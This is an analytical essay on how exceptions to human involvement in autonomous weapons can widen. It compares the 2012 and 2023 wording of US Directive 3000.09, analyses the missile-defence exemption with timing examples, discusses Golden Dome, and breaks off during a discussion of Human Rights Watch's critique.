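# How exceptions to human involvement in autonomous weapons can widen, and how monitoring might prevent it

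## Autonomous weapons, human involvement and what counts as an exception

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets on its own once a person has switched it on. Such weapons have existed for decades, many of them to defend ships and bases, and advances in artificial intelligence (AI) are making new kinds practical. Governments and campaigners have responded by adopting or proposing rules that keep people involved in decisions to use force. These rules usually make exceptions, most often for defence against missiles that arrive too fast or in numbers too large for a person to approve each shot.

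The worry is that such exceptions will widen. Permission to shoot down missiles might come to cover drones, then crewed aircraft, then attacks far from anything that needs defending, without anyone deciding that it should. Whether this happens is a question of fact, but people who argue about it often have different weapons or rules in mind.

### Three kinds of weapon

Much of the debate uses definitions from the United States, which issued its first policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012. The revised version is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), or Directive 3000.09 for short. Its categories depend mainly on who picks the target.

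A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. For example, a pilot may fire a homing missile at a chosen enemy aircraft, and the missile then steers itself towards it. Software may also find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot, provided that the operator chooses which targets to engage. The department counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a selected group, but not "any tank of this model", so a weapon that searches for a type of tank is autonomous even if a person specified the type.

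Autonomous weapon systems are weapons that need no further action by an operator after activation. This definition doesn't require AI, and it covers older and simpler weapons than many people imagine. In their draft paper *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out that it includes landmines, missile interceptors and anti-radiation missiles, which attack radars.

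An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon whose operator can watch it and stop it, but need not approve each engagement. The standard example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980. According to the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a sailor normally controls the gun directly, but switches it to an automatic mode when more threats come in than a person can track. In that mode, it engages them faster than any human could. Navy ships have relied on the Phalanx in the Red Sea against missiles fired by the Houthi movement in Yemen. The operator's ability to stop such a weapon does not make it semi-autonomous, and the same gun can change category when a sailor switches its mode.

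These definitions may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Secretary of War (the defence secretary) 90 days from 5 June to update the directive, with a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and there is no clear public sign of a new text. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the categories need updating because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

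### In, on and out of the loop

Politicians and generals mostly use different terms. A human is "in the loop" when the weapon cannot fire without a person's command, "on the loop" when a person oversees it and can override it, and "out of the loop" (or "off" it) when nobody is involved after activation. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) finds the phrase "in the loop" as early as 1965, in a NASA review of artificial intelligence that divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without.

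These labels roughly match the three kinds of weapon. The pilot with a homing missile is in the loop, the sailor beside a Phalanx in automatic mode is on it, and whoever laid a landmine is out of it. The match is rough because the label depends on which process one calls the loop. DiNapoli illustrates this with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The driver, who steers and sets the speed, is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but on it if the loop is keeping distance, which the driver only monitors.

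The drones the US Air Force wants to fly alongside its fighters raise the same difficulty. A former Air Force secretary compared the pilot's role to calling plays in football. Some would describe that pilot as "in the loop" and others as "on the loop", while a former NATO secretary general has described a person who gives only the initial order as "out of the loop".

The phrase has a second defect, probably the worse one for anyone writing rules, which is that it sets no minimum for the quality of human involvement. An operator who presses "approve" every two seconds without looking is still in the loop. DiNapoli would drop the phrase partly for this reason. Horowitz would also drop it, because he thinks it implies continuous oversight that even conventional weapons do not have. DiNapoli and Horowitz disagree about what should replace it.

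### Two standards for the human role

Horowitz prefers the standard already in American policy. A Department of Defense directive requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. The directive's glossary defines neither "appropriate" nor "human judgment". Horowitz takes the standard to mean that a human makes an informed decision before the use of force and is accountable for it.

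That decision can come well before the strike. One of his examples is a future missile with an AI seeker, fired where communications have failed. It looks for a target only after launch, and nobody can recall it. On his reading, it still meets the standard because a commander authorised the use of force and an operator launched the missile.

Many states and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots favour a rival standard, "meaningful human control". It is generally the stricter of the two, though it has no single agreed definition. American governments have consistently opposed the phrase because, according to Horowitz, it implies a degree of supervision that many existing precision-guided weapons do not receive, let alone unguided ones. This is a fair objection if control means watching a weapon all the way to its target, since nobody can recall an ordinary bomb. The objection is much weaker if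 people can also exercise control earlier, by deciding where, when and against what a weapon may act.

DiNapoli understands control in this second way. He wants the department to establish it by various means and at different stages of a system's development and use, and he thinks American practice already amounts to such a standard, "albeit in a disjointed form". If he is right, the two standards are more similar than their supporters suggest, and much of the disagreement is about whether to write down a minimum. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for tighter limits, sees a bigger difference between them. It credited the department with being serious about having a policy, but judged the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks.

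### What the American exceptions are exceptions to

Horowitz shows that the American directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop, and that its drafters left the words out on purpose. Nor does it prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. The common account of American policy, that a human must be in the loop except in missile defence, is therefore wrong about the requirement. Horowitz is not neutral, since his own Pentagon office rewrote the directive and he wants the armed forces to adopt autonomy faster. But anyone can check his reading of the directive against the text, and it holds. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, had made the same point about the 2012 version.

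The directive does add senior review. Three top officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces field them. Supervised defences of ships and bases against missile attack are among the weapons exempt from this review, but testing, legal review and the standard of appropriate human judgment still apply to them. An American exception of this kind therefore removes the senior review but leaves the general duty of human involvement in place.

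How much the exemption matters depends on how useful the review is, and accounts of the review differ. CSIS called it "incredibly rigorous", while Horowitz describes a simple checklist drawn from existing rules. If Horowitz is right, little is lost when a weapon skips the review, and a wider exemption would do limited harm. But each exempted weapon misses a serious check if the CSIS description is accurate.

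Other American rules can require a person in the loop. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a person in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Rules of engagement, the orders that set when forces may fire, can require the same for conventional weapons. DiNapoli quotes a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office who said in 2021, in a discussion of small drones, that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". An exception to a rule like that would waive the requirement for human approval itself.

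Officials sometimes blur the difference. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg News, in a report NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may describe current practice, but Directive 3000.09 does not require it.

### Five forms an exception can take

A weapon can escape a rule through an exemption from review or in at least four other ways, some of which leave much clearer evidence than others.

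The least visible kind of exception is exclusion by definition, where the wording of a rule leaves the weapon out from the start. In 2017 British military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The Ministry of Defence could then state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Lundgren and Wood think the definition was apparently written to serve that political aim, and the ministry has since softened it. The US Department of Defense achieves a similar effect by listing what its directive does not cover. The list includes mines, so a clear example of a weapon with nobody in the loop falls outside the main American policy on autonomy.

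When officials exempt a weapon from review, they accept that the rule covers it but excuse it from an approval that other weapons need. An exemption from a design or timing rule affects the firing of the weapon more directly. For example, a navy might require an operator to approve every shot, or require every weapon to have a means of recall, but exempt its missile defences. The American directive does not require approval for each shot, so it needs no exemption from that requirement. The orders on small drones that the colonel described in 2021 are the kind of rule that could acquire an exemption.

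A waiver is narrower, at least in principle, because a named official sets the rule aside in a particular case. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive senior review in "cases of urgent military need", and the directive sets no time limit on such a waiver. The White House limited exceptions more tightly in its 2026 memorandum, though on a different matter. The memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies. Agencies may make exceptions to that rule for no longer than a year, and their heads must report each one in writing within 30 days.

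Finally, officials can reinterpret a vague standard without changing its text. Horowitz's examples show how much "appropriate" can cover. They range from the Phalanx, with a sailor beside it, to the missile that finds its own target, to an autonomous aircraft that hunts enemy bombers under a commander's mission order. He finds human judgment in every case, though the person is further removed from the individual shot in each successive example. This is not improper, since a standard built on the word "appropriate" is supposed to vary with the weapon and the setting. But reinterpretation produces no amendment, signature or date, so it is the hardest of the five to detect from outside.

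### Creep and its neighbours

In the context of autonomous weapons, regulatory creep is the gradual widening of an exception beyond the reasons first given for it, without an open decision to change the rule. In debates on deregulation, critics of red tape use the phrase in nearly the opposite sense, to describe the growth of regulation itself, as when guidance becomes mandatory.

A widening exception differs from an open change of policy, which requires an identifiable choice by someone with the authority to make it and a record that outsiders can find. When the White House orders a new version of the directive in a published memorandum, the change is open, even if people think it unwise. A harder case came in April 2026, when the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without telling the public. According to NDTV, the new text anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human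 monitoring", in place of the current practice in which a human initiates them. A Joint Staff spokesperson described a comprehensive process that had taken several years, so the change was deliberate. But the document, though unclassified, was not available to the public, and outsiders had no record of the change until reporters obtained it.

Exception creep differs from breaking a rule because each user can point to wording that seems to allow the latest step. By contrast, the Department of Defense forbids its combatant commanders, the senior officers in charge of operations, to use a weapon outside its exemption without specific approval, and a commander who does so commits a breach.

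Over-reliance on machines is a separate problem, in which operators may trust a system so much that they approve whatever it proposes. The rule and its exceptions stay the same, but humans contribute less to the decisions. This can make creep more likely, because an approval that has become a formality is easy to give up.

Some widening is also deliberate and done for good reasons. Horowitz argues that the war in Ukraine showed the need for more autonomy, since jamming can cut the link between an operator and a remotely piloted weapon. He also reports that officials who wrongly believe the directive forbids autonomous weapons hold back systems that policy would allow. A growing number of autonomous weapons is therefore weak evidence of creep.

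### A test for creep

Three questions help to tell creep from the things that resemble it:

1. What reason did officials give for the exception?
2. Does that reason cover the new case?
3. If it does not, did anyone openly decide to extend the exception?

An exception is working as intended if the reason for it covers the new case. If the reason does not cover the case but someone with authority openly extended the exception, the policy has changed and people can debate the merits. Creep occurs when officials apply an exception to a case its reason does not cover and nobody with authority has openly decided to extend it. Sometimes officials recorded no reason, which is a flaw in the exception and makes creep hard to prove or rule out.

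In an invented case, a navy allows a ship's gun to fire automatically because more missiles may arrive at once than a sailor can track. Some years later, crews are leaving the automatic mode on against single, slow boats. The original reason does not apply to a lone boat that a sailor has several minutes to examine. If the practice simply passed from ship to ship, the exception has widened by creep. If the navy's leadership announced and defended the extension, that was a change of policy. If thirty fast boats attacked at once, the original reason might well apply, in which case using the automatic mode would not be creep.

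## Why missile defence is given an exception

The case for letting missile defences fire without a person's approval predates modern AI. The US military began to automate its air defences after the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security. In the 1980s the Army introduced Patriot, a land-based air defence system, and the Navy introduced Aegis, which defends ships. Both have an automatic mode for raids too large for their operators to handle. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, cites an estimate that at least thirty countries had supervised defences for attacks that might come too fast for humans to respond.

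### The argument

Speed is only part of the case. The whole argument has five premises:

1. The attack leaves too little time for a person to approve each shot.
2. The target is an object, such as a missile, with nobody inside.
3. The weapon acts only within a limited space around whatever it protects.
4. People will die if the defenders do nothing.
5. A person has chosen to switch the system on.

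A defender would want automatic fire because an incoming missile threatens lives and leaves little time to respond. Everyone else might tolerate it because the system can fire only at certain targets within a limited space, so a mistake would probably destroy a machine over empty sea. The person who switched the system on can also be held responsible for what it does.

Two American weapons outside missile defence suggest that officials have taken the limits on target and space seriously. In 1979 the Navy fielded CAPTOR, a mine that was moored in deep water, listened for submarines and released a torpedo at any that sounded hostile. CNAS rates the risk of a wrong attack as extremely low, because there was nothing civilian at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. LOCAAS, a small missile that could search 62 square miles for hidden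 missile launchers, passed its tests, but defence leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially over larger areas or longer searches.

The threat to life is hard to measure, though easy to accept. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* estimates that missile defences saved hundreds, if not thousands, of lives in recent Middle Eastern fighting. This is an advocate's estimate, and it covers missile defence as a whole. The case for the exception depends on how many lives would be lost if a crew had to wait for approval, which is presumably a smaller number.

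The United States exempts some missile defences from senior review. An incoming missile may leave no time to approve a shot, but officials still have months or years to examine the weapon before a ship carries it. The exemption therefore has to be justified by low risk and long experience rather than by the need for speed.

### How much time a crew has

The best case for automatic fire is a missile that skims the sea. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth curves away beneath them, so a ship cannot see a low missile until it comes over the horizon. With heights in metres and distance in kilometres, a standard approximation is:

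distance ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

A radar 20 m above the water can first detect a missile flying at a height of 5 m when it is about 27.6 km away. At 0.3 km/s, just below the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship about 92 seconds later.

The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the radar takes 5 seconds to establish a track, the interceptor has to hit the missile at least 5 km from the ship, and the interceptor takes 5 seconds to fly that far. These are round numbers for illustration and don't describe any real system.

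| Missile speed | Time from horizon to ship | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 km/s | 92 seconds | 65 seconds |
| 1 km/s | 28 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 1.7 km/s | 16 seconds | 3 seconds |

A trained operator could approve a shot within 65 seconds, and perhaps within 13. In three seconds, the operator could press a button but hardly judge anything, and would have no time for a second shot if the first missed.

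The fastest missile in the table travels at about five times the speed of sound, the usual threshold for a hypersonic weapon. Chierici (2025), in *Intent at Hypersonic Velocity*, argues that such missiles leave people "virtually no window to verify the threat". This is true of a missile that appears 28 km away, but many hypersonic weapons are glide vehicles, which separate from a rocket and glide and manoeuvre at high altitude, where sensors can see them from much farther away.

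Suppose the defenders detect a glide vehicle 1,000 km away, coming at 2 km/s. It will arrive in 500 seconds. If tracking takes a minute, and the interceptor needs two minutes to meet the vehicle 200 km out, 220 seconds remain for a decision. That is over three times as long as the crew would have against the much slower sea-skimming missile. The vehicle's manoeuvres complicate the decision, because they can hide its destination until late in the flight. Still, whether a person has time to approve a shot depends as much on detection range as on speed.

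Detection range also depends partly on what a government buys. A radar on an aircraft at 9,000 m has a horizon of about 400 km for the same low missile, which at 1 km/s gives over six minutes of warning. A ship on its own has only the radar on its mast, which gives 28 seconds. If a government could have given its crews more warning and chose not to, it is partly responsible for their lack of time.

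### When many arrive at once

Even slow threats can use up the available time if there are enough of them. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) reports that an attendee at the Pentagon event contrasted a dozen or so missiles from North Korea or Iran with possibly hundreds from Russia or China, and called this a "quantity challenge" on top of the time challenge.

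Even small drones can leave little time for human approval. A drone flying at 150 km/h, first seen 1 km away, arrives in 24 seconds, which is enough for a quick decision about one drone. If twenty arrive together and one operator has to approve each shot in turn, the operator has 1.2 seconds for each.

Saturation is a stronger argument than speed, but it depends on how the defenders organise the work.

 

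Five operators dividing the drones between them would have six seconds for each one, or a single operator could approve fire against the whole group at once. Sometimes the weapon, rather than human approval, limits how fast the defence can respond. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) point out in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* that a laser can engage only one target at a time and must hold its beam on it for seconds. If each drone took four seconds, the laser would stop six of the twenty before the rest arrived, even with no human involved.

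### Hard cases

A ship's close-in gun, such as the Phalanx, fits the argument best. Suppose it can hit a missile only within the last 2 km. A missile at 0.3 km/s crosses that distance in under seven seconds, and one at 1 km/s takes two. The gun covers a small area, and the crew will probably die if it doesn't fire. But the argument also assumes that the target is an object, which may not hold even here. Saxon describes the Phalanx as a defence against planes as well as missiles, and a plane may have people in it. Whether the assumption holds depends on what is flying towards the ship, not on the design of the gun.

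The argument is harder to apply to rocket defence over a city. Ignoring air resistance, a rocket launched at 45 degrees takes about 45 seconds to travel 10 km and 90 seconds to travel 40 km. A person might well have time to approve a shot at one rocket, but not at each rocket in a large salvo. The defended area is small but full of people, and wreckage from a successful interception can fall on them. Chierici thinks that interceptions at high altitude rarely harm bystanders directly, but that defenders must still count the risk from debris. The exception was acceptable at sea because the area was empty, so "limited space" is not quite the right premise.

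A machine may be better than a person at part of missile defence. It can calculate almost instantly whether a rocket will land on a street or in a field, and hold fire if the rocket is heading for the field. That calculation doesn't determine how much risk from debris to accept in exchange for stopping a warhead, but officials can decide that long before the attack.

The decision is even harder when what looks like a missile may be a crewed aircraft. An airliner cruises at roughly 0.25 km/s, close to the speed of the slowest missile in the table, but nothing that carries passengers flies at five times the speed of sound. Chierici therefore suggests that hypersonic threats may be easier for a machine to tell apart from civilian traffic. This supports a narrow exception, because the missiles that leave people the least time to decide are also the ones with the fewest innocent explanations.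 Slower objects are more ambiguous, but they usually leave more time to check.

Drones in large numbers don't fit that pattern, because they are both hard to identify and too numerous to check one by one. In January 2024 an attack drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. According to Gopalaswamy and Dant, it arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor. An automatic defence might have saved the soldiers, or it might have shot down both drones, and the mistake would have destroyed only a friendly drone. If the returning aircraft had carried a crew, the same mistake would have killed them. CNAS notes that Patriot and Aegis can revert quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby, though human operators of both systems have shot down crewed aircraft by mistake.

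### Golden Dome

The largest test of the argument, Golden Dome, is still being planned. It is President Trump's proposed shield for the United States against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. In *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* (2026), Guetlein put the cost at about $185 billion through 2035. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options* describes a plan leaked from the 2025 industry day, which had three layers of interceptors on land and one in space. The interceptors in space would be in low orbit and strike missiles at several stages of flight, including the boost phase, when the rocket is still burning.

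Officials have not described the human role consistently. In March 2025 Frank Lozano, the Army general in charge of buying missiles, said the service needed "more autonomously operated systems" but expected "trigger points" at which the software would have to hand a decision back to a person (Defense News, *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome*, 2025). Slides at the industry day that August mentioned an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", which officials did not explain. Outside government, two people have described a smaller human role. Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton told Defense One at a separate conference that AI could move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and cut a firing crew from a dozen to two. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, went further and argued that command and control had to make decisions without human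 input (Sherman, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*, 2025).

The government's language moved towards automation in 2026. In April Major General Mark Piper, of the joint US–Canadian air defence command, called for replacing systems that depend on human-speed decisions with a network that responds in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. In his written testimony to the Senate that month, Guetlein focused on faster and more numerous missiles and did not mention who would approve a shot. He was more specific in August, saying that he wants operators to choose the amount of automation, "from none to fully automated", and expects them to choose more as a fight speeds up, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System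 Needs AI* (2026). In September he said that the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, according to Gopalaswamy and Dant.

That last remark is hard to reconcile with the argument from speed. A surprise attack begins in peacetime, when the system would be waiting for human approval. If a person can approve the first shots in time, the case for automatic fire is weaker than officials suggest, at least until the attack becomes too large for a person to handle. Otherwise, somebody would have to turn up the automation before the first launch, based on a warning that might be wrong.

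Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has made the most explicit case for automatic fire. In a podcast covered in WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026), he imagined having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said an operator might not be able to tell by eye what to aim at, and that an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would happen in space, against something "trying to get you". He also told Pirate Wires that stationing people in orbit to find, target and shoot the missile would be impractical.

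The operators' location is a weak argument for the exception, since operators on the ground already control satellites. The 90-second figure is a stronger argument. A missile travelling at 2 km/s covers only 180 km in that time, so the figure makes more sense as a brief opportunity to shoot than as the length of an attack from China. An interceptor in orbit would have such brief opportunities, because it can hit a missile in its boost phase only until the engine stops burning, and only if its orbit brings it close enough. Gopalaswamy and Dant conclude that nobody could decide on each shot in a large attack, because the system would have seconds to match interceptors to hundreds of missiles while telling the missiles apart from decoys and debris.

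The threat to life is also strongest here, because the missiles may carry nuclear warheads. The other premises are weaker. There are few bystanders in space, as Michael says, but interceptors that orbit the planet do not stay near what they protect. In the boost phase, they would fire at a target above or close to another country minutes after launch, when a missile can look much like a rocket carrying a satellite or a crew. A mistaken shot could start a crisis between nuclear powers even if it killed nobody, whereas a ship's gun that destroys the wrong object a mile away is unlikely to do so.

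These interceptors may not be built. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026) reports that they are no longer an intrinsic part of the programme and will be included only if they are affordable. By August 2026 the competing companies had passed the first of four tests, and Guetlein said a decision on production would come only after the last. A limited first stage of Golden Dome is due by 2028 and the full version by 2035, according to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*. So there is still time to decide what the system may do without human approval.

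### Moving approval earlier

The main objection to the exception is that people can still approve the use of force when they have no time to approve each shot. If there is no time during the attack, they can decide beforehand. A commander might authorise automatic fire for the next ten minutes, in one sector, against anything approaching at more than twice the speed of an airliner. Against the twenty drones, an operator could use the 24 seconds to make one decision about the whole group instead of twenty separate decisions.

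Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, want interceptors in orbit to follow rules written and tested in advance, as Israel's public warning system does. They point to Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can trigger a warning within seconds with no human in the chain. Officials wrote the rules beforehand and have tested them against thousands of real launches. Firing an interceptor is more dangerous than issuing a warning, however, because a false shot may destroy an aircraft, while a false alarm sends people to shelters unnecessarily.

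Defenders of the exception can reply that approval given in advance is of a different kind. The commander has approved a description, such as "anything this fast from this direction", without seeing the object that the weapon will hit. Under the American definitions, this is the difference between an autonomous weapon and a semi-autonomous one. Circumstances can also change after the commander decides. A friendly aircraft may enter the sector, or an enemy may learn what triggers the system, and no one would be there to notice that a particular radar contact looks wrong.

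Michael has a more practical complaint that nobody can foresee every case. Anthropic, an AI company, had sought to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons. By his account in Mint's *Pentagon vs Anthropic*, the company offered one exception when he raised the hypersonic missile and another when he raised a drone swarm. He decided that exceptions would not work because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. In its response to the podcast, Anthropic pointed to an earlier statement that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Michael's complaint has some force against a supplier's contract that lists permitted weapons one by one, but much less against a military rule that sets conditions, because a limit on speed, place or duration can apply to a weapon nobody has thought of yet.

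The reply is right that something is lost when approval moves earlier, but how much depends on how broad the approval is and how long it lasts. CNAS describes American autonomous weapons as limited to particular classes of target, within a set area and for a set time. Each limit narrows the gap between what a person approved and what the weapon hits. Guetlein's adjustable automation may or may not leave a person deciding about a particular raid. If an officer raises the level of automation after warning of a raid, for one region and for an hour, a person has made a decision about that raid. If it stays at full automation through years of peace, the person who set it there has decided very little about any later raid.

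## How the United States worded its exceptions in 2012 and 2023

The United States has published two main versions of its exemption for supervised defences. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the first in November 2012 as part of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, signed its replacement in January 2023.

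In May 2017 the Department of Defense reissued the 2012 directive with changes that it called administrative. The exemptions stayed the same, but the new version omitted a deadline under which the directive would have expired in November 2022 unless officials reissued, cancelled or recertified it within five years. The practical loss was small, because Human Rights Watch cites a department-wide rule that officials must update or cancel every directive within ten years. Still, the department had described the removal of a safeguard as administrative, so it is worth comparing the wording itself and not just official summaries.

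### The limits side by side

Both versions require senior review of an autonomous weapon unless an exemption covers its intended use. The table compares the exemptions for supervised defence. The 2012 text has one, while the 2023 text has two: one for protecting things with people inside and one for protecting things without. A "platform" is a ship, vehicle or aircraft.

| Limit | 2012 | 2023, people present | 2023, nobody on board |
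|---|---|---|---|
| What the weapon may target | Targets other than people | Materiel (equipment) | Materiel |
| What it may defend | Manned installations and platforms | Installations with personnel, and platforms with personnel on board | Deployed vehicles and vessels that are remotely piloted or autonomous |
| Where it may stand | On board the platform, or in static defence of the installation | On board, or elsewhere on a network | No stated limit |
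| How urgent the attack must be | Time-critical or saturation | Time-critical or saturation | No stated limit |
| Whether an operator supervises | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 2012 exemption therefore covered only places and craft with people in them. A supervised gun defending a boat with no one aboard needed senior review.

Neither version mentions missiles. The exemption depends on the urgency of the attack, so rockets, drones, aircraft and boats could all have qualified since 2012 if they came fast enough or in large enough numbers. A navy officer who uses a supervised weapon against a drone swarm is acting within the 2012 wording, so such use is not evidence that the exemption has widened.

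### People as targets, and people inside them

The 2012 and 2023 directives excluded human targets in different words. The 2012 directive exempted supervised weapons "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The 2023 version limited the exemption to "materiel targets", materiel being the military's term for equipment. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, thinks the substance is the same. His examples of materiel in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* are aircraft, vehicles, rockets and missiles.

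Two of those four often carry people. Both versions bar an exempt weapon from selecting a person as its target, but neither bars it from selecting a crewed aircraft. Missile defence is usually justified on the assumption that nobody is inside the target, but the United States never wrote that assumption into its exemption. This gap was already in the 2012 version, and the 2023 revision left it unchanged.

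### Weapons away from what they protect

The 2012 text allowed "onboard defense" of a ship or vehicle. The 2023 text allows "onboard and/or networked defense", so the weapon can be somewhere other than the ship or vehicle it defends. For example, if a ship's radar detects a low-flying missile, a launcher on a second ship or a nearby island can fire at it.

For bases, the change is less clear. The 2012 text referred to "static defense" and "local defense" but did not explicitly require the weapon to be at the base. Scharre reads it as requiring the weapon and the people to be in the same place, so that someone could shut the weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text explicitly covers a weapon that is not at the installation, which he describes as an expansion.

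Networked defence is useful when another launcher has a better shot or the threatened ship has run out of interceptors. But the operator then depends on a communications link to stop the weapon. The launcher's surroundings may also differ from the ship's. For example, the ship may be alone at sea while the launcher protecting it stands beside a village.

The 2023 glossary contains a partial safeguard. The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators stop it before it does unacceptable damage, even after a failure, and lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. On a strict reading, a distant weapon that keeps firing after its link goes down is not operator-supervised and cannot use the exemption. But the directive does not state this explicitly, and a programme office in a hurry might prefer a looser reading.

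The 2012 and 2023 versions both use the word "local," but neither defines it or sets a maximum distance. The word was easier to interpret in 2012, when the weapon had to be on the ship it defended.

### Defending vehicles with nobody on board

The biggest change is the exemption for defending remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. As Scharre points out, the department can now put a supervised weapon such as Aegis on an uncrewed craft without the special approval that the 2012 directive required.

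He also noticed that the new clause leaves out the phrase "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". That phrase contains three limits, and the new clause has none of them:

- The attack need not be too fast or too large for a person to handle. A supervised gun could qualify while protecting an uncrewed vessel from one slow boat.
- The defence need not be local. An uncrewed vehicle can go deep into enemy territory, and the exemption goes with it.
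- The weapon need not intercept anything. The clause requires only that it be used "for defending" the vehicle, so an official could argue that destroying a missile launcher that threatens a drone also counts.

The third point is an inference from the wording, and there is no public evidence that the department reads it that way. Under that reading, the weapon would still need an operator who could stop it. Like any exempt weapon, it would skip only the senior review.

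The case for exempting these defences is weaker than the case for exempting missile defence on a ship. If the defence of an empty boat fails, the usual loss is money and equipment, so the threat to life that justified automatic fire is often missing. However, an uncrewed vessel has no sailor on board to react and may be protecting crewed ships behind it. That could justify a fast defence in some cases, but it doesn't explain why the drafters dropped the requirement that the attack be urgent, and the directive gives no reason.

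### Where the revision is stricter

In other places the 2023 text is stricter than the 2012 text. Both versions exempt semi-autonomous weapons from senior review, but the 2023 version excludes any weapon with an autonomous mode from that exemption. Scharre concludes that a weapon with such a mode must be reviewed, and mentions Aegis and Patriot. This is true only if no other exemption applies, and the automatic mode of a ship's own defences can still be exempt under the clause on crewed platforms.

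In 2023 the department also defined "specific target group", a term it had used in 2012 without explanation. Until then, a developer might have argued that a weapon searching for one model of tank was semi-autonomous and therefore exempt. Scharre considers the definition the most significant clarification in the directive.

The 2023 text omits a safeguard from the 2012 exemption, which required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not select new targets after losing communications. A drone designed to pick its own targets when its link fails would generally still need senior review, because it would have an autonomous mode. A supervised weapon defending the drone might be exempt from that review, though this again depends on whether an operator can really stop it without a link.

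Other additions apply to exempt weapons too. Autonomous weapons must now complete their engagements within a geographic area, as well as a time frame, that fits the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must stop or get further input from an operator. Scharre takes this to rule out weapons with no limits in time or space, though the directive leaves the size of the area to the commander.

The 2023 directive's most useful addition for detecting creep may be a documentation requirement. According to Scharre, nothing in the purchasing process under the 2012 directive forced officials to ask whether a weapon needed senior review. Under the 2023 directive, the department's head of acquisition must ensure that purchasing rules require officials to document any decision that a weapon is exempt, both before development and before fielding. The directive does not require them to publish these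 records. Officials must also send some modified weapons back for review.

### The waiver

Unlike the exemptions, the waiver can release any autonomous weapon from senior review. In both the 2012 and 2023 versions, only the Deputy Secretary of Defense can grant it, but the 2023 revision made it easier to request.

In 2012 the request had to come from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The 2023 text lists the Vice Chairman and three under secretaries (the department had split the acquisition job in two). It joins them with "or" instead of "and", and Scharre infers that any one of them can now ask without the others' agreement. The 2023 text also shortens "urgent military operational need" to "urgent military need", which might cover more emergencies, although nobody has shown that the department intended this.

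The 2012 waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 waiver has no such restriction, but a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews of the weapons they buy or modify. The 2023 waiver could, however, remove the extra step in which senior officials verify that the legal review is complete.

The waiver also leaves in place the duty to design weapons that allow appropriate levels of human judgment, but it removes the check by officials on whether that duty has been met.

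### Human Rights Watch's criticism and the department's reply

Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School assessed the revision in February 2023. They objected that it kept the waiver and still did not define "appropriate", and that the public could not see how the review worked. They also thought clearer procedures might speed up the development of autonomous weapons.

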